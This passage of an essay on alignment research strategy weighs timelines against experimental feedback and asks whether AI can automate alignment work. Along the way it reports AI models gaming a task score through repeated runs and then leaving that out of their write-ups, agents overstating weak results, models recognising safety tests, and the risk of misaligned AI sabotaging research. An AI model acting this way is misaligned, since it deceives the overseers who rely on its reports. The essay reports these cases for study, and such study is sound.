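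The calculation favors experiments by assuming that they could eventually expose every mistake. If 30 percent of mistakes never show up in a model weak enough to be harmless, experimenters with good transfer would score 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, after twenty years, barely ahead of the theorists.

### What could lower transfer

The passage of time alone can reduce how well today's alignment work transfers to later systems. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers or large language models. He advises people who take later dates seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to the details of today's world.

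A deliberate slowdown may reduce transfer less than a technical dead end would. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment.

The researcher can choose between experiments and theory without knowing what transfer will be. Let *q* be her probability that it stays at 0.9, and suppose that otherwise it falls to 0.4. With twenty years left, experiments score 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) on average, which beats theory's 0.61 if *q* is above about 42 percent. So if *q* is between about 42 and 50 percent, she is right to prefer experiments even though she thinks transfer will probably fall.

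She can also start looking now for evidence about transfer. In *The Plan*, his annual account of his research, John Wentworth described at the end of 2025 how one might train several kinds of neural network on data from real physical systems, then look for ways they all represent those systems alike. A finding that held for every kind of network people have tried would be more likely to hold for the next kind than a finding about transformers alone.

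Wentworth hopes theory can do better still. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time nearly all the detail is useless for prediction. Only a few quantities still help, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is a fact about the gas, so it holds for both human and superintelligent observers. A theory of alignment built from facts like this would not depend on how developers construct their models.

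One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the approach would extend to human values, because concepts such as love or humour may come much less naturally to an AI with a different design than to human minds. That would lower the theory's transfer value. In the worked example, the transfer values for theory and experiments are both guesses. If they fell to 0.5 for theory and 0.4 for experiments, theory would score 0.38 after twenty years and experiments would be slightly ahead again.

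### Wentworth's 18-month threshold

According to Wentworth's 2022 rule of thumb, timelines matter to the choice of alignment research only if AGI might arrive within about 18 months, so most changes in timelines are irrelevant. He suspected that the true threshold was below six months but chose 18 to allow for people underestimating how long projects take. The rule removes the deadline as a reason for choosing experiments but doesn't affect the argument from empirical feedback.

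Wentworth noted when he proposed this rule that most forecasters were very confident AGI would not arrive within 18 months, but they no longer are. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 gave a 10 percent chance of AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year. Under Wentworth's rule, a researcher who takes that forecast seriously should let timelines affect her choice of research. Moving her estimate from two years to twenty could change what she should work on, but moving it from twenty to fifty should not.

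Wentworth used a longer threshold, about five years, for recruiting and training people. An organisation may have to choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study and an experienced one who can contribute now but is probably near the limit of their ability. If AGI is more than five years away, he would invest heavily in recruitment and mentorship. Forethought likewise thinks outreach to students is worth much less if AI research is automated in 2027 rather than 2035.

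Some commenters thought that differences in timelines should matter over a longer range. One commenter, sudo, compared alignment with self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration quickly might rely on special road markings, detailed maps and a lot of messy code for particular situations. A company that wants to solve driving in general would probably develop a better learning system. In alignment, the quick option might be to find a better way of confining an AI, which could gain a few weeks, and the slow option might be to define agency.

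If Wentworth is right that good foundational work helps many approaches at once, the worked example undervalues theory, which could be useful well before its first five-year cycle ends. His own experience since then is mixed. His main result from 2023 and 2024 mathematically describes which summary of a physical system contains everything relevant at a distance. At the end of 2025 he wrote that one could reasonably call it the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date, and he was still looking for the next one.

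Jacob Cannell, another commenter, argued that the work that matters becomes less abstract as a technology gets closer. Scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their early designs, so by then it was too late to influence flight through basic theory. If AGI was less than ten years away, Cannell thought nearly all the important exploratory theory already existed, and it was probably unwise to begin a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI was less than five years away, he suggested that researchers become research engineers. His thresholds are longer than Wentworth's because he counts the time needed to produce ideas as well as to deploy them. But aerodynamics may be a poor guide to alignment, where researchers still disagree about the basic principles.

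In a longer reply, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, Nathan Helm-Burger mostly agreed with Wentworth's premises but not with the conclusion. He thought AGI was about 15 years away if AI contributed little to its own improvement, and perhaps five if AI began to speed up research substantially. He also considered an explosive case, in which a model improves itself without much more computing power and people lose control within a month or two. He gave that about a 5 percent chance of beginning in the next five years and perhaps 10 percent in the five after that. He argued that with as little as five years left, mentorship and research that takes many consecutive years lose expected value.

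In Helm-Burger's explosive case, AGI could arrive early and still look unfamiliar, which doesn't fit the usual short-timelines argument. He thought mainstream machine learning was unlikely to cause it, and worried more about attempts to copy the human brain or a lucky discovery by a small academic group. He therefore also wanted alignment researchers to be less confident that they would be working with models like today's. Four years later, the leading systems still come from mainstream machine learning, which makes early but unfamiliar AGI look less likely, though he never gave it a high probability.

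He proposed building a secure place to test AI systems, where researchers could run a system of any architecture very slowly, wipe its memory and repeat a test, or suppress chosen parts of it. He thought the effort would not be wasted if AGI came later than he feared. The facility would probably keep more of its value than a discovery about one kind of network, because researchers could reuse the equipment even if they had to repeat every experiment. One commenter warned that a system's good behaviour would prove little if it learned that it was inside a simulation. The commenter was right to worry, because models have since begun to recognise safety tests.

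### The case for postponing experiments

The low transfer of 0.4 in the worked example applies to findings about the models of 2026, but experimenters can switch to newer models as they appear. In 2044 they would be testing models only two years older than AGI. If transfer over two years is 0.9, an experimenter who started then with no earlier results would still score 0.68, compared with 0.4 for findings about today's models and 0.61 for theory.

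Theorists lose much more by waiting. If they began in 2036, they would have time for only two cycles, and their score would fall from 0.61 to 0.41. So on these numbers, longer timelines are a reason to start slow work immediately and leave much of the quick work until later. But the calculation leaves out what happens after a team finds its mistake, and a team that finds one in 2045 has very little time to develop a better idea.

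Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers the case for waiting in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (2025). The argument is that today's models are much less capable than the ones people worry about, so safety research will be worth much more once researchers have models closer to that level. Greenblatt thinks this is "mostly right", but he gives some reasons why experiments on models as weak as today's could keep their value.

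Someone who accepts that better models give better feedback might also conclude that researchers should help build them sooner. In *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala wondered why hardly anyone mentioned this view, even to reject it. He reasoned that alignment researchers need to understand how AGI works and can't yet, so more capabilities research might help them find out. He added that progress would probably be slower now than in a future with more computing power. On this view, the reason for waiting becomes a reason to speed up, which would use up some of the extra time that made waiting possible.

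In 2016, Christiano thought the problem was already nearly as tractable as it would ever be. If so, there is much less to gain from waiting. He allowed that having AGI might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. He also put a limit on how much they could gain by knowing its design in advance. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different solution, a researcher who picks one at random has a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Telling her the right design therefore makes her work at most four times as valuable. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

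Ord had reached a more pessimistic estimate two years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He attributed this to what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see a threat less clearly the further away it is. They may work on the wrong risk or choose the wrong way to address it. They may also do work that somebody else would have done anyway, or that later tools would make much easier. At the time, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI.

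Ord's factor of ten is compatible with Christiano's limit, because Christiano was counting only ignorance about the design of AGI. If the most likely design has a 25 percent chance, that ignorance accounts for a factor of four at most, and the other problems on Ord's list could account for the rest. Christiano's claim also fits theoretical work better than experiments. A theorist in 2016 could already reason about a hypothetical model that deceives its makers, but waiting nine years made a great difference to experimenters, because nobody in 2016 could have run the 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's ability to recognise a test.

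Ord did not recommend waiting for everything. He thought some kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- Course setting, or finding out that people are heading in the wrong direction, saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- Training and other lasting improvements in ability pay off for longer.
- An early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later.
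- Some research has to happen in stages, each of which depends on the one before, so extra people can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about the last of these. The examples he knew from business suggested that people need to start only a couple of years ahead. If alignment theory is like that, the case for starting it twenty years early is weaker than the worked example implies, because the example's five-year cycle is an assumption.

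Ord's remarks about course setting are the most relevant to experiments. He allowed that researchers may need to do some specialised work early to learn whether a risk is credible or which parts of it to focus on, and experiments can provide that information. For example, the results that led Google DeepMind's team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders would have saved less effort if they had come five years later. But a researcher who spends those years perfecting a detector for one of today's chatbots is doing the kind of specific work Ord would postpone. A researcher with twenty years should therefore keep running the experiments that could end a whole line of research, and delay more of those that only improve a tool for current models.

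Some experiments on small models may also be less out of date than they look. Greenblatt expects computing power to limit safety research more tightly once AI systems do most of the work, which would make small models attractive even when much stronger ones exist. He imagines an experiment that needs a million runs of a model, and an AI researcher that can set it up with the compute of a thousand runs. Using ten times as much compute on the set-up would be worthwhile if the experiment could then use a model that needs a hundredth of the compute per run. The total would fall from the equivalent of 1,001,000 runs of the original model to 20,000. Greenblatt says the smaller experiment would lose some of its value in practice. But if much of the later research uses models about as capable as today's, a method for testing them could be useful in 2046 even if AGI is very different.

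### Planning without a known date

Planning to start experiments two years before AGI requires knowing when AGI will arrive, and nobody does. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 percent interval runs from three years to a hundred. If a researcher accepted that forecast and postponed her experiments until the late 2030s, AGI could easily arrive first.

Owen Cotton-Barratt used this uncertainty to answer Ord's original essay. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued from diminishing returns, as Christiano did a year later, that work counts for more if AI comes early. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, and multiplied three ratios to find the relative value of an extra hour spent on each case. The median estimates he collected from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were:

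- 0.22 for the chance of early arrival relative to late arrival.
- 1.5 for how relevant present work would be if AI came early, relative to its relevance if AI came late.
- 10 for the total work that people would eventually do on the late case, relative to the early one.

The product is 3.3, so an hour aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much as one aimed at the late case. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to the total now keeps it 1 percent higher permanently. In this model, late arrival gives the extra work longer to grow. The same 0.22 is multiplied by 3, an estimate of how much more work people had already done on the late case. The result is 0.66, so an hour aimed at the late case is worth about 1.5 times as much as one aimed at the early case.

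Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between these models. He warned that they were crude and that using another person's estimates could reverse the answer. Even the model that favours late arrival would favour early arrival if early arrival were more than a third as likely as late arrival. Many people who follow AI would now put its relative likelihood well above that.

In 2026 Ord thought that governments and academics were doing too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may be underrating projects that need five years or more to produce results, including foundational research. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the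 best about half the time once they account for when transformative AI might arrive.

The first commenter in a discussion of *Broad Timelines* thought that most people should concentrate on early dates anyway, partly because work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if it comes soon. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

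The worked example has the same asymmetry. Experiments score at least 0.4 if AGI takes twenty years, but theory scores nothing if it takes two. Suppose AGI is either two years away, with probability *p*, or twenty, and assume the low transfer of 0.4 for the later date. Experiments then score 0.68*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and theory scores 0.61(1 − *p*). Experiments score higher if *p* is above about 23 percent, even though they would score lower if AGI were certain to be twenty years away.

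That threshold depends partly on the assumption that an unfinished theory is worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people could give a very incomplete theory to AI researchers to continue. If that raised theory's score in the two-year case from 0 to 0.2, experiments would need *p* above 30 percent.

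## How AI research labour changes both arguments

In the worked comparison, theoretical work with a five-year research cycle scored nothing if AGI was two years away. That calculation assumed that people do all the research. If AI systems can do alignment research before AGI arrives, they might need only months for work that would take human theorists years.

### Handing over an unfinished theory

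Vladimir Nesov built an argument on the possibility of AI doing alignment research in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025). Whoever first puts AI to work on alignment will have to tell it what to work on, and the obvious candidates are research programmes that people have already described clearly. Even a very incomplete programme gives them another option, so they rely less on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing. People can also steer an AI better along a line of research they understand well, so any progress they make before AI takes over the work improves their instructions.

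Nesov thinks this can justify work that humans alone would need decades to make practical. He means agent foundations and decision theory (the study of rational choice) more than tools for reading models' internals, which may be useful soon anyway. Even someone who is certain that AI will take over AI research in two years can accept his argument, because it doesn't require long timelines to be likely.

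Nesov disputes half of the short-timelines argument's last premise, the claim that alternatives to work on present systems cannot pay off in time. He can accept the other three premises. He argues that by the deadline theorists need only a theory clear enough for a capable newcomer to continue, not a finished one.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the post, thought short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because every hour spent on it is an hour not spent on testing existing models or on policy. The figure is a guess, but a discount of that size would nearly restore the original argument. With two years left, theory would score 0.06, a tenth of its twenty-year score. A researcher unsure whether AGI is two or twenty years away would need a 25 percent chance of early arrival to justify choosing experiments, only slightly more than the original 23 percent.

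Charbel-Raphaël also worried that the programme might be wrong, in which case the AI would inherit the mistake and entrench it. This objection is serious because a handover passes on, untested, any error the theorists missed. An AI might find the flaw if people asked it to look, but they would need a way to tell whether its criticism was right.

A third complaint was that the argument suits people who already do theory and want a reason to continue. That is a reason to want estimates from people with less at stake, but it doesn't make the argument false.

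Somebody also has to choose to run the programme. One commenter concluded that theorists should work on their credibility with the leaders of AI companies, who may control most of the AI workforce. Another replied that outsiders could use the models that companies sell, since competition keeps the best public models close to the frontier. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, or to stop selling models that were too dangerous. If progress sped up, a lag of 90 days could become a large gap in ability. There was some gap by November 2026. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic refers to an internal model that is more advanced than the one the company had just released, but reasonably close to it.

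Nesov's plan needs AIs that do honest research, and several commenters doubted that such AIs would be available. An AI that takes over work on a theory in 2028 will probably be a close descendant of today's models. Even a committed theorist therefore has a reason to want other people to study current models, since she will need their methods to tell whether her AI assistants are misleading her.

### Sorting research by how people can check it

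The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of checking the work could be a major obstacle to automating alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three classes according to the checks that are available:

- "Number-go-up" research has a clear numerical measure of success. An example is reducing how often a model cheats to obtain a reward.
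- "Normal science" relies on experiments, on formal methods such as mathematical proof, or on both. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research here.
- "Conceptual research" has to be judged before experiments or formal methods can help much, so people can only think about it and argue. Carlsmith's examples include describing how AI might cause a catastrophe, clarifying what an agent is, and planning an overall strategy.

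The classes depend on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Research can also change class. Claims about models that deceive their trainers once rested on argument alone, but researchers can now test some of them.

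This division splits theoretical work, because a theorem about neural networks can be formally checked, but the decision to study that theorem, or to define a word like "deception" in a particular way, often can't be. Carlsmith classes an attempt by Christiano and colleagues to define when a model can be defended against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) as conceptual, even though the definition is mathematical. He also classes Google DeepMind's safety plan as conceptual.

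How well people can check research matters for automating it, because developers improve a model by grading its work, and poor grading may train it to produce research that merely looks good. People have a fairly strong record of judging experiments and proofs, and a much weaker one in philosophy, where disagreements persist for centuries. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating experimental alignment research than work that is harder to check. He would then use large numbers of automated experimenters to improve methods for checking that other work.

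He suggests an experiment of this kind with string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Developers would keep some recent results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory well enough to judge those results would then use the model to try to reproduce them. If they succeeded, their methods of questioning and checking the model might also work in other fields where the supervisors know too little. The design resembles Cotra's sandwiching and has the same limitation, which is that most questions in philosophy or long-range forecasting have no known answers to check the model against. Carlsmith notes that philosophers do often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful, so researchers could start with such narrow questions.

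If an AI points out a gap in a theory, a person can usually see that the gap is there, but she can't confirm that nothing is missing just by reading the AI's report.

Used in this way, feedback becomes a reason for choosing what to automate. Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2046, people should be quickest to trust AI researchers with work whose errors will show. But the advice for human researchers may then be the reverse of what the empirical-feedback argument usually recommends. If AI can soon run experiments cheaply and reliably, people may contribute more by doing the conceptual work that AI does badly or that nobody can check. They can't leave every experiment until then, because they need experiments to learn whether the AI researchers are reliable.

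### A forecast of which research AI will speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, published in January 2026, applies similar reasoning to ten areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities. Its author, Jan, asked in which order AI would speed them up tenfold. He didn't try to forecast dates, but he thinks the order matters tremendously. If capabilities research reached that speed in 2030 and alignment research in 2032, capabilities would make twenty years of progress at today's rate in the two years between, while alignment might make little more than two.

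Jan scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning that the factor makes a speed-up easiest. He then gave each factor a weight. Averaging his scores within each group shows where the difference comes from:

| What makes a speed-up easier | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
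| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The software that turns models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, followed by more efficient training and use of models, at 7.09. The highest-scoring safety area was testing for dangerous capabilities, at 5.93. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, and would have scored far lower without a perfect 10 for needing little computing power.

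If we remove feedback from the model, the average scores become 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, so the gap almost disappears. Weak feedback also lowers the overall score of alignment theory, which scored only 1.38 on that factor. If theorists could check their work as easily as engineers can measure training efficiency, which scored 9.12, theory's overall score would rise to 6.29, above every other area of safety. Computer-checked proofs might make checking that easy for the part of alignment theory that consists of theorems.

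The individual numbers deserve little trust, because Jan spent about a week on the project, is quite unsure of the weights, and averaged his own judgements with ratings from three chatbots. One commenter argued that Jan had underrated a coming difficulty for capabilities research. As models become able to do tasks that take weeks, testing whether a new model is better will also take longer, unless developers find a quicker measure. Safety researchers can often learn something from short tests. Jan accepted that the commenter knew more about this, but he still considered feedback the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

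He advises safety researchers to find more problems with measurable answers and to write detailed research proposals, because a good proposal means the AI has to supply less insight. This partly supports Nesov, since a theorist who may not live to see people complete her programme can still do some of the thinking that an AI would otherwise have to do. Jan also suggests that people concentrate on insight and on imagining possible dangers, and put off engineering that AI will soon do well.

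### What AI could and couldn't do in 2026

AI has improved rapidly at mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems for testing models. An Anthropic model available in early 2026 had solved fewer than 10 percent. It also reports that an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Millennium Prize problem that impressed Patel is a more famous case. Proving things is therefore unlikely to remain the slow part of alignment theory.

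AI did much worse when researchers asked it to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to improve on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

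GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 failed to improve performance. By a more generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI still has difficulty both having ideas and carrying them out.

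Both models abused the task's numerical score, though having such a clear score should have made the task suit AI. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A rising score is good feedback only if somebody checks why it rose, and that takes human time.

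Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for use of the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

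The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget unspent. The agents also made poor use of good feedback. Automated reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

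This counts against the simplest version of Nesov's plan, in which a theorist leaves a question for an AI to answer. The evidence is limited, because there were only two papers, and the reviewers had already settled on their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures can't be due only to Opus 4.8 or its software.

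AI may still speed up people who do the judging themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those assigned Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. This is a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The task was narrow and easy to score. The study also compared two models with each other, so the total benefit from AI could be larger.

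Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their task than models would have done a year earlier. But judgement was still a weakness in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Whether the theorem describes the right problem

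Famous open problems in mathematics suit AI better than much of alignment theory does, because mathematicians have already agreed on exactly what they want to prove. In alignment, deciding what to prove is a large part of the work.

Suppose a theorist defines a deceptive model as one that asserts something it represents internally as false. She asks an AI to prove that a training method never produces such a model, and a computer verifies the proof. A model trained this way could still mislead people by telling them only the truths that support a false conclusion. The theorem would be correct, but it wouldn't rule out this kind of deception. If the AI also chose the definition, it might pick one that made the proof easy, much as the models in Epoch's test found an easy way to raise their scores.

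The theorist can test her definition of deception by training small models to mislead people by lying, leaving things out, or answering a slightly different question, and then checking which ones meet the definition. AI would make it easy to try hundreds of variations. The test would cover only the kinds of deception that a person or an AI had thought of, but it could show her that the definition was wrong before an AI had built a large theory on it.

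### The comparison with faster theory

We can rerun the worked comparison assuming that AI shortens theory's research cycle. We also assume that AGI is two years away, each cycle still has a 30 percent chance of exposing the team's mistake, and theory's transfer is still 0.8. Experiments score 0.68, as before.

| Theory's research cycle | Cycles in two years | Theory's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |
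| 2 years | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.41 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.61 |
| 4 months | 6 | 0.71 |

With a six-month cycle, theorists are as likely as experimenters to find their mistake, and they score lower, at 0.61, only because their transfer is slightly lower. With a four-month cycle, they score higher than experimenters.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to get if any part of the cycle stays slow. Suppose people spend one year of the original five-year cycle deciding whether the definitions are right. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the cycle would still take a year and theory would score 0.41. The score would be the same if AI researchers could cut the cycle to six months but became available only after half the time had passed. AI could also make each cycle faster but less informative. If a six-month cycle had only a 10 percent chance of exposing the mistake, because nobody could properly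 judge what the AI produced, theory would score 0.28.

AI will probably help experimenters too. If it only halves the length of their cycle, which is close to the speed-up in METR's pilot, they complete eight cycles in two years and score 0.85. Theory can't reach that score however much AI speeds it up, because its score is capped at its transfer of 0.8.

The effect is larger for someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive. The researcher who thinks it is either two or twenty years away expects findings about today's models to have a transfer of only 0.4 over twenty years. If AI cuts theory's cycle to six months and doesn't speed up experiments, theory scores 0.61 in the early case and 0.8 in the late one. She should then prefer experiments only if she gives the early date more than an 84 percent chance, compared with 23 percent when people did all the work. If AI also halves the experimenters'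 cycle, the threshold falls to about 62 percent.

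## Which argument moved researchers

A researcher who already knows what she believes can use the thresholds in these worked examples to choose what to study, but the thresholds don't explain why so many researchers came to study present systems. Over the past ten years, AGI has come to seem closer and experiments have become more informative, often at the same time, so either argument could have persuaded them. Perhaps neither did, and they studied present systems because jobs and grants were available for that work.

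Researchers' own accounts of their reasons are the most direct evidence, especially when they say what they would do if AGI were further away. But people often explain a choice after making it, and they may pick the reasons most likely to persuade their readers.

What researchers did when their timelines changed is harder to fake than the reasons they gave, but the events that change timelines usually change other things too. A new model that makes AGI seem closer, for example, is also a better subject for experiments.

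Hiring and funding can explain the change in the mix of research even if no researcher changed their mind. They are weak evidence of what researchers believe.

### What Christiano argued in 2016

Christiano's 2016 essay gives three grounds for making prosaic AGI the main focus of alignment research: the work is easy to start now, it is important, and nobody has shown that it is hopeless. He discusses timelines only under importance, in the passage with the tenfold guess. Under importance he also argues that prosaic AGI is likely enough to matter, and that any other kind of AGI would probably share some of its techniques and so some of its problems. Removing the timelines passage would weaken his case but leave most of it intact. The passage supports working on prosaic AGI, but it doesn't help researchers choose between experiments and theory.

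In the essay, Christiano accepts that building prosaic AGI would produce useful experimental data, but he denies that a lack of such data was holding back alignment proposals. He argues that nobody knew how to write code for the approaches he had in mind, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. He contrasts this with AGI itself, where a programmer could already write down something that might work with enough computing power and adjustment.

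Christiano writes that working with "a concrete model that we have available now" is among the best ways to make progress on alignment, even if a big change in how people think about AI is certain. By "model" he more likely meant a concrete picture of how AGI might work than a trained network that someone can test, as the word suggests today. He was discussing prosaic AGI, which didn't exist.

In the essay, he imagines developers using reinforcement learning to run an organisation that maximises its profit. It might beat human companies at making products, influencing governments and extorting people. Its shareholders could keep the gains only while they controlled its hardware and its reward signal. Nobody has to build this organisation to see the gap between rewarding an easily calculated number and getting a system to do what its owners want.

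In 2016 Christiano thought that the details of AGI's design might become critically important later, but that the field hadn't reached that point. The essay therefore argues from short timelines and the value of thinking concretely, but not from empirical feedback. Researchers who accepted his target and then built a programme of experiments on it needed some further reason for the experiments.

### Reasons given from 2016 to 2026

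Two later statements are especially useful because they explain a change of direction. MIRI (2024) announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why a team that studies the insides of models changed its approach. The table lists them with the main statements from earlier sections.

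| Statement | On timelines | On experimental feedback | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | Work may count for ten times as much if AI comes within fifteen years | Missing data is not what holds proposals back | Aligning prosaic AGI, by any method |
| MIRI, 2020 | Its experimental programme was too slow for the time left | It could not tell why the programme had failed | Looking for new plans |
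| Cotra, 2021 | Practical know-how is especially valuable if AGI is near | People get better at hard engineering by improving prototypes | Practising supervision on existing models |
| Christiano, 2021 | Wants methods that work whatever the timeline | Expects to make faster progress on paper | Theory, with experiments in parallel |
| Anthropic, 2023 | AI could have an enormous impact within a decade | Researchers need contact with real models | Experiments, including on large models |
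| MIRI, 2024 | Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time | Not among its reasons | Policy and communication |
| Google DeepMind's safety plan, April 2025 | Methods may have to be ready by 2030 | Repeated tests can show when an assumption fails | Methods that fit current training |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Gives extra weight to AGI within two to five years | Feedback matters even if AGI is twenty years away | Experiments on measurable tasks |
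| Christiano, 2026 | High risk of takeover within three years | Watching methods fail may not show how to fix them | Theory, as a backup |

Cotra, Anthropic and both groups at Google DeepMind favour work on present systems. All of them give experimental feedback as a reason and mention that powerful AI may come fairly soon. But MIRI in 2024 and Christiano in 2026 also thought time was short, and they chose other work. You can make a good guess at what someone will work on if you know that they trust experiments to reveal their mistakes, but not if you know only that they expect AGI soon.

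That favours the empirical-feedback argument, though less than it might seem. Someone who had chosen experimental work for the salary would probably also say that experiments are informative, because believing that is very close to believing they are worth doing. The table also covers a few prominent people and organisations rather than a random sample of the field.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

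The DeepMind team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. During 2025 the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to particular problems that it thinks people must solve before AGI arrives.

The team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks". If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, a proxy task would be to suppress that behaviour in a current model, since nobody can study the future ones yet. Anthropic's researchers partly did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team's old approach was also experimental, and the team changed it largely because it had learned too little from scores such as reconstruction accuracy.

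Google DeepMind sets out the beliefs its argument depends on. One is that the main priority is for AGI to go well, though the team would work in roughly the same way towards other long-term goals. Another is that its work should pay off within about ten years. The team stresses that AGI timelines are not the only reason for this. It thinks tighter feedback loops would still matter if AGI were twenty years away, because long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps and research with feedback gets further for the same effort.

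The team makes a separate argument from timelines. It is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but thinks arrival within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. It considers these short timelines the most important cases to influence. It adds in a footnote that they are also some of the easiest to study, since present systems will be better stand-ins for the ones that matter. The team concedes that readers who are confident in very long timelines won't share all of its urgency.

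The passage ends by saying that either of "these two points" is enough to justify some of the approach. The wording is ambiguous, but the two points seem to be the need for experimental feedback and short timelines. If so, there may be no single answer to which one moved the team. The need for feedback would lead the team to much the same work even if timelines were longer, and short timelines might do so even without the need for feedback.

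The team's reasons for changing course when it did are a better clue, and all three concern what researchers could learn from experiments. The team says that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and recognising tests, which people had predicted for years but barely observed before 2025. It also says that researchers had become better at training a chosen flaw into a model, which lets them test a flaw-finding tool against a known answer, and that ambitious reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Shorter timelines are not among the reasons, though relatively short timelines appear as background in the closing appeal to other researchers.

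Readers may suspect that the team needed to look useful to Google. The team denies this and says it has a lot of autonomy, but the denial is weak evidence because people under that kind of pressure may not notice it. The team also points out that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who work outside the companies building AGI, had argued for broadly the same approach. This is better evidence, since none of them has to justify a budget at Google.

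### Ngo's objection

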